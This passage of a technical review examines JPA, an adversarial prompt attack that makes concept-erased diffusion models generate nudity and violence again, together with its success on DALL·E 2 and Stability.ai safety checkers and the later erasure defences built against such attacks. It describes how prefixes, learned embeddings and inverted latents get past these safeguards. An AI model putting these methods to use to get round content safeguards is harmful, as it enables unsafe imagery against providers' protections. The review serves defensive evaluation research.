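The first version of the paper used a better-suited measure, a similarity score called TRR that rates how closely each picture matches its prompt. Ma and colleagues reported an average of 0.72 for JPA and 0.42 for Ring-A-Bell, which is more direct evidence that keeping the original words preserves the scene. The published paper omits TRR and adds CLIPScore, which for the erased models measures how well pictures from successful attacks match the single word "nudity". JPA scores highest, which confirms that the concept is present, but the score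 does not measure whether the rest of the scene is preserved.

FID rises to 161.29 with BERT as the surrogate and to 168.56 with T5. Both scores are worse than that of random text on ESD, so these prefixes seem to disturb the scene more than random text does.

JPA's pictures are, on average, only slightly lower in quality than those from the original prompts. Their average Inception Score, which is higher for clear and varied images, is 2.73, compared with 2.90 for the original prompts. On FMN, JPA's score is much lower, at 1.95.

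### Speed

The published paper reports that JPA takes 6.72 minutes per prompt, about a quarter of the 26.29 minutes for UnlearnDiffAtk, the next fastest attack. Ring-A-Bell takes 62.50 minutes. But in the first version of the paper, Ma and colleagues list 6.72 minutes for a five-token prefix and 8.15 minutes for the seven-token prefix used in the main results. The published paper therefore combines the shorter prefix's run time with the longer prefix's success rate. On ESD, the shorter prefix succeeds only 49.61% of the time.

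At 8.15 minutes, JPA would still be the fastest by a factor of about three. But the 26.29 minutes for UnlearnDiffAtk matches, to the hundredth of a minute, the time that Zhang and colleagues had measured on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card. This suggests that Ma and colleagues copied the figure, and if so, the two times may come from different hardware. JPA's advantage over Ring-A-Bell is probably too large for hardware alone to explain, and it makes sense because JPA searches for only seven tokens, while Ring-A-Bell searches for 16 or 77.

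### Online services and safety checkers

Ma and colleagues also tried JPA on four image services: DALL·E 2, Midjourney, Stability.ai and PixArt-α. In the main text, they show selected pictures from each and conclude that JPA can bypass the services' defences. An appendix to the NAACL version, which the preprints lack, gives success rates of 11.97% on DALL·E 2 (17 of the 142 prompts) and 7.04% on Stability.ai (10 of the 142). For Midjourney and PixArt-α, they provide only pictures.

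The rates are far below those for the erased models. In the second version of the paper, Ma and colleagues explain that most prompts did produce a picture, but the services' image checkers then intercepted it. JPA's objective does not account for these checkers. The researchers also found the services better protected against nudity than against violence.

The seventeen successes prove that DALL·E 2's defences had gaps, and an attacker may need only one success. How much JPA contributed is less clear, because the appendix gives no success rate for the unmodified prompts or for random text, a comparison that was revealing on the erased models. QF-Attack failed on every prompt, and Ma and colleagues left out Ring-A-Bell because its prompts need manual editing.

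The JPA paper gives no success rates for individual safety checkers. Its table uses ticks and crosses to show that JPA passes text-based, image-based and text-image checkers, but a tick could mean a 90% success rate or a single successful image. The same table gives Ring-A-Bell a cross for text-image checkers, but Hsu and colleagues had already tested its Union variant with Stable Diffusion's bundled checker and found that it still succeeded on 22.11% of nudity prompts on ESD, down from 55.79% without the checker. On SLD-Max, the rate fell from 57.89% to 15.79%. Similar tests of JPA would show how well it works against erasure and a filter together.

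### Choice of concepts and starting prompts

In the first version of the paper, which covered more than nudity and violence, Ma and colleagues listed "African" among "dangerous concepts", alongside zombies. They built the concept direction from word pairs that treat African and European people as opposites. This definition wrongly treats an ethnic group as a safety hazard, and a test built on it would count an ordinary picture of a Black person as unsafe. The NAACL version drops the concept, but its list of words barred from the prefix still includes "African" and "Asian" among terms for sex and gore.

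In a later preprint, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the attack is less effective when it starts from entirely harmless prompts, though they don't say by how much. The NAACL version no longer mentions this limitation. The omission matters because all the published success rates come from I2P prompts, which already contain unsafe meanings. JPA keeps the original prompt and adds a prefix, and getting an unsafe image from an already suggestive prompt is easier than introducing the unsafe concept into a picture of a house by a lake.

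## What the results say about concept erasure

Ma and colleagues conclude from JPA's success that erasure methods leave the concept in the model. They reason that these methods change how the U-Net removes noise, or steer it during sampling, but don't change the text encoder, so its embeddings still represent the concept. In their account, an unusual prompt can then produce an embedding that the safeguard doesn't cover, and the U-Net draws the concept from it.

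The last step needs evidence of its own, because "the concept remains in the model" can mean several things, which need different tests:

- The text embedding still represents the concept.
- The U-Net can still draw the concept.
- Erasure only cut the link between familiar words and the U-Net's ability.

### What JPA supports

The claim about the text embedding is true of all four removal methods. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) confirmed it directly for Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *TEA*. They trained simple classifiers on the encoder's internal vectors, and at every layer these could separate prompts with sexual content from matched prompts without it. This result isn't evidence about the U-Net, because a concept direction depends only on the encoder.

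JPA's results are also evidence about the U-Net, because each test ends with an image. Seven tokens of text hold far too little information to specify an image, so the U-Net must have supplied most of what the detector found. This evidence adds little for SD-NP and SLD, which leave the U-Net's weights unchanged, or for FMN, which let most prompts through without any attack. It adds more for ESD, where JPA succeeded on about 67% of prompts and random text on 38%. Random text is nearly as informative as JPA here, because any prompt that brings the concept back shows that the U-Net can still generate it.

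An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on the detector. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, found that NudeNet, the detector used in the JPA paper, often flags censored or non-explicit pictures. When they used a vision-language model as a stricter judge, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on only 5.6% of prompts against ESD, compared with 80% in tests using NudeNet by Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. JPA's 67% would probably also be lower with the stricter judge, but it would be unlikely to reach zero, since Ring-A-Bell still succeeded 20% of the time against ESD.

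The claim that erasure only cut the link from familiar words to the concept is partly right. *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the U-Net's noise estimates before and after ESD erased "nudity". The estimates changed clearly for "nudity" and "naked" but only slightly for three related words, as we would expect if ESD had mainly changed the response to the word it trained on and its closest synonyms.

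ESD weakened the model's response to many ordinary descriptions of nudity but left gaps for unusual ones. Yin and colleagues measured a nudity rate of 92% for the unprotected model on the 142 nudity prompts that the JPA paper also used. The JPA paper reports a rate of about 11% with ESD, even though few of those prompts name the concept.

### Reaching the concept without ordinary words

A prompt attack can only use tokens in the vocabulary. Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) removed that limit in *M-ErasureBench*. They erased ten everyday objects, such as airplanes and cats, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 using ESD, UCE and Receler. UCE rewrites cross-attention weights with a formula, while Receler fine-tunes a small number of parameters and trains against adversarial prompts. They used 150 prompts per object and an object detector to measure how often the erased object reappeared, which they call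 the concept reproduction rate.

Besides ordinary and Ring-A-Bell prompts, Weng and colleagues tested two kinds of input that aren't text. One is a learned embedding, a token vector found by textual inversion. The other is an inverted latent, the starting noise that would produce a given picture, found by running the sampling process backwards from that picture. The erased model then generates from this noise. For both kinds of input, they compared fitting the input on the erased model (white-box) with fitting it on the original model (black-box).

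| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt naming the object | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Ring-A-Bell prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Learned embedding, black-box | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Learned embedding, white-box | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Inverted latent with empty prompt, black-box | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Inverted latent with empty prompt, white-box | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

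The learned embeddings are strong evidence that the U-Net can still draw the objects, because a single vector holds far too little information to describe a picture in detail. On ESD, a vector fitted to the original model worked 41% of the time, while one fitted to the erased model worked 91%. Erasure therefore seems to have changed which embeddings produce the object far more than it reduced the model's ability to draw it. JPA's default search chooses tokens using the original encoder, not the erased U-Net, so its success rate may understate how much of that ability remains.

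The inverted latents are weaker evidence despite their higher rates. The starting noise carries information about the reference picture, so running a nearly reversible process backwards and then forwards can restore the picture with little reliance on what the model has learned about the object. Weng and colleagues themselves note that the inverted latent preserves information about the concept.

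Xiang and colleagues used a related test, TINA+, which searches for starting noise without any text. It recovered nudity in 42.4% of cases on the unprotected model, 39.0% on ESD and 44.9% on FMN, so by this measure erasure had barely reduced the U-Net's ability to generate it. TINA+ also starts from pictures, but its success rate against Xiang and colleagues' own defence was zero, so it doesn't simply reproduce those pictures on every model.

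The same test shows that a model that resists prompts may still be able to draw the concept. STEREO, a defence that repeatedly searches for adversarial tokens and erases what they recover, held six prompt and embedding attacks to success rates of about 1% or less, but TINA+ succeeded against it 47.5% of the time. Attacks can therefore prove that some of the ability remains, but not that it is gone.

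### Training against attacks

Developers first responded by including attacks in the erasure procedure. AdvUnlearn, which several of the researchers behind UnlearnDiffAtk introduced in 2024, alternates between two stages:

1. With the model's weights fixed, search for an adversarial input that makes the partly erased model draw the concept.
2. With that input fixed, update the weights so that it no longer works.

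Each round exposes a gap that the previous update left. AdvUnlearn normally updates the text encoder, so it also removes the fixed target that JPA relies on.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested 13 methods with Ring-A-Bell prompts for nudity, violence and horror, generating ten pictures per prompt. AdvUnlearn cut the number of unsafe pictures by 94% compared with the unprotected model, while the two ESD variants cut it by 24% and 15%. Chen and colleagues call AdvUnlearn the most robust method, although SLD-Max did slightly better in their tests, at 96%. Their preference still makes sense for downloadable models, where a user can switch SLD off.

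SLD-Max looks much stronger here than in the JPA paper, where Ring-A-Bell succeeded on 58% of nudity prompts against it. The two studies measured success differently. Ma and colleagues used Ring-A-Bell's Union variant, while Chen and colleagues used a different detector and counted every picture, so a prompt that worked once in ten tries added little to their total.

S-GRACE, from Yin and colleagues, improves the search stage. A thorough search compares noise estimates at many noise levels, which takes a lot of computation. S-GRACE instead uses a single noise sample and adds a second objective that keeps the adversarial embedding close, by cosine similarity, to the concept in the original CLIP encoder. It then trains the text encoder to move these embeddings away from the concept while keeping them near a related, harmless meaning. The whole procedure takes four minutes. S-GRACE reduced UnlearnDiffAtk's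 success rate for nudity to 12.68%, compared with 21.13% for AdvUnlearn and 73.94% for S-GRACE without the second objective.

JPA also maximises cosine similarity to a target built with the original CLIP encoder, so S-GRACE trains against inputs that may resemble JPA's. That is a reason to expect S-GRACE to resist JPA to some extent, but it is weaker on broader concepts. UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeded against it on 37.62% of violence prompts and 73.47% of prompts about illegal activity. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that learned embeddings can recover erased concepts.

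AEGIS, from Li and colleagues, edits the U-Net instead. ESD steers the model away from its noise estimate for one word, but that word may lie at the edge of a group of related meanings. AEGIS searches for an embedding nearer the centre of the group and steers the model away from that embedding. This change alone cut UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate on ESD from 76.05% to 26.06%. The full method also trains against adversarial prompts. To protect other concepts, it removes any part of an update that would push the weights further from their original values. With these additions, the success rate was 8.45%.

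Li and colleagues restricted every method in their comparison to editing the U-Net. Under that restriction, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against AdvUnlearn 64.79% of the time, about three times the rate in Yin and colleagues' tests. The set-ups differ in other ways too, but the gap suggests that much of AdvUnlearn's strength comes from editing the text encoder.

### Changing the text encoder

Two later defences edit the encoder without searching for attacks. *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models* (Ahn and Jung, NeurIPS 2025) introduced Distorting Embedding Space (DES). For each of 6,911 unsafe prompts, DES finds the safe prompt with the least similar embedding and subtracts the "nudity" direction from that embedding. It then trains the encoder to map the unsafe prompt to the result, while safe prompts keep their old embeddings. DES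 also aligns the embedding of "nudity" with that of an empty prompt. Ahn and Jung designed this step to stop attacks like Ring-A-Bell from extracting a useful concept vector, which JPA also needs.

DES took 90 seconds to train. It reduced the average success rate of four sets of ready-made adversarial prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 78.04% to 0.52%. On FLUX.1, a newer model with more than one text encoder, the average fell from 56.38% to 8.86% in the detailed results, though the abstract gives 9.47%.

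TEA, from Farashah and colleagues, trains the encoder in competition with a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator learns to tell the token vectors of unsafe prompts from those of matched safe ones, and the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. A separate term keeps the safe prompts' vectors near their original values. The reasoning behind this is a bound on how often the model draws the concept:

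R(unsafe prompts) ≤ R(safe prompts) + d/2

R is the probability that a picture contains the concept, and d, which runs from 0 to 2, measures how well the best available classifier can separate the two groups of embeddings. If safe prompts produce the concept 1% of the time and d is 0.1, unsafe prompts can produce it at most 6% of the time. The bound doesn't guarantee robustness against JPA, because it applies to the average over a given distribution of prompts, while an attack searches for exceptions. In tests with ready-made prompts from Ring-A-Bell, P4D and MMA-Diffusion (another gradient-based attack), TEA averaged 1.14%, practically the same as DES at 1.18%.

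A changed encoder might weaken JPA because the default attack tunes its prefix on the original CLIP. The defended encoder converts the same tokens into different vectors, which may no longer make the U-Net generate the concept. This is an inference, since neither paper tested JPA. The drop in JPA's success rate with BERT and T5 is consistent with it, but a retrained CLIP is much closer to the original than BERT is, so the drop could be smaller.

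An attacker who obtains the defended encoder could use it directly to search for prompts. Ahn and Jung came closest to testing this with attacks that had full access to the defended model. Ring-A-Bell, which uses the same kind of target embedding as JPA, succeeded on no prompts, compared with 0.93% for its ready-made prompts. MMA-Diffusion rose only from 0.40% to 1.82%. UnlearnDiffAtk, which also uses the U-Net, reached 18.31%, so DES is less robust than the very low averages for ready-made prompts suggest.

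TEA and DES block the route from text to the concept but leave the image generator unchanged, so it can still draw the concept. That may be enough for an online service, but a user with a downloadable copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 could undo the protection by replacing the defended encoder with the public original. TINA+ showed the same limit in AdvUnlearn by recovering nudity in 44.9% of cases, slightly more than on the unprotected model.

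### Redirecting the picture itself

VisualErase is meant to remove the model's ability to generate a concept. Xiang and colleagues start with pictures that contain the concept and edit each one to make a matching picture without it. For nudity, they used 109 such pairs, in which the edit adds clothing and keeps the person, pose and scene. They then train the U-Net to turn a noisy version of each original into its edited version.

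The method only has to change the noise that the U-Net should predict. In normal training, the noisy picture is z_t = α·z + σ·ε, where z is the clean picture, ε the noise, and α and σ set the mix. VisualErase replaces the correct answer ε with

ε′ = (z_t − α·z′) / σ

where z′ is the edited picture. Suppose one number in the original picture is 1.0 and its edited counterpart is 0.2, with α = 0.8, σ = 0.6 and ε = 0.5. The noisy value is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1, and the new target is (1.1 − 0.16) / 0.6 ≈ 1.57. If the U-Net predicts 1.57, removing that noise gives 0.2, the edited value.

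VisualErase trains the U-Net to make this prediction both with the prompt and without text. The text-free training matters most. When Xiang and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style using only the prompted version, TINA+ still recovered it 66% of the time, compared with 2% for the text-free version alone and 0% for both together. Another term keeps the U-Net's response to the edited pictures unchanged.

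For nudity, six of the seven attacks never succeeded and MMA-Diffusion succeeded 0.1% of the time. For Taylor Swift's likeness, no attack succeeded more than 8% of the time. This is the best evidence so far that erasure can reduce the U-Net's own ability to generate a concept, though the training covers exactly the text-free path that TINA+ tests. None of the seven attacks fine-tunes the model further. Weng and colleagues cite work by George and colleagues in which fine-tuning on a few samples restored erased concepts, which should be harder if a defence has truly removed the ability.

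### The cost in image quality

The table compares the defences against UnlearnDiffAtk, the attack most of these studies use, on nudity. FID and the CLIP score measure image quality on everyday captions, and a higher CLIP score means the pictures match their prompts better. Each pair of values gives the unprotected model first, then the defended one. Farashah and colleagues show the attack success rate for TEA on nudity only in a chart, where it is the lowest of the methods they compared.

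| Defence | Part changed | Success rate | Rate on ESD in the same study | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn, tested by Yin and colleagues | Text encoder | 21.13% | 80.00% | 14.05 → 15.04 | 31.34 → 29.30 |
| S-GRACE | Text encoder | 12.68% | 80.00% | 14.05 → 15.01 | 31.34 → 29.44 |
| AEGIS | U-Net | 8.45% | 73.24% | 16.70 → 17.43 | 31.1 → 30.3 |
| DES | Text encoder | 18.31% | 60.56% | 16.57 → 15.44 | 26.46 → 25.52 |
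| TEA | Text encoder | – | – | – → 13.96 | 31.45 → 30.72 |
| VisualErase | U-Net | 0.0% | 5.6% | 14.0 → 15.5 | 26.6 → 26.6 |

We can't rank the defences by comparing rows, as the rates on ESD show. VisualErase's rate of zero comes from the study with the strict judge, in which even ESD looks robust against this attack. VisualErase's advantage is clearer under TINA+.

Robustness usually reduces quality somewhat, but the newer defences lose only a little on these measures, while earlier methods often lost much more. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the three SLD settings cut unsafe pictures from Ring-A-Bell prompts by 32%, 74% and 96%, with FIDs of 24.02, 27.72 and 33.43 respectively. MACE, which edits cross-attention using unsafe pictures, achieved an 85% cut with an FID of 51.24.

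A low attack success rate means little without FID and CLIP scores. When Yin and colleagues removed the part of S-GRACE that protects other concepts, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate fell to zero, but FID rose to 87. They note that a model that can't generate coherent images "is trivially robust". FID and CLIP scores can still miss damage to concepts close to the erased one. Chen and colleagues found that SalUn, a method that retrains the weights most sensitive to the concept, suppressed body parts such as feet and armpits more than the ones it was meant to remove.

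None of these studies ran JPA. They mostly used Ring-A-Bell, P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk and MMA-Diffusion, so their figures don't measure robustness to JPA. Ring-A-Bell is the closest substitute, but JPA had the higher success rate on ESD, and a defence that stops one could still let the other through. *Erased but Exploitable* reports that newer erased models such as MACE and Receler still fail against some prompts. Simple text filters can easily detect unreadable prompts, probably including many of JPA's.
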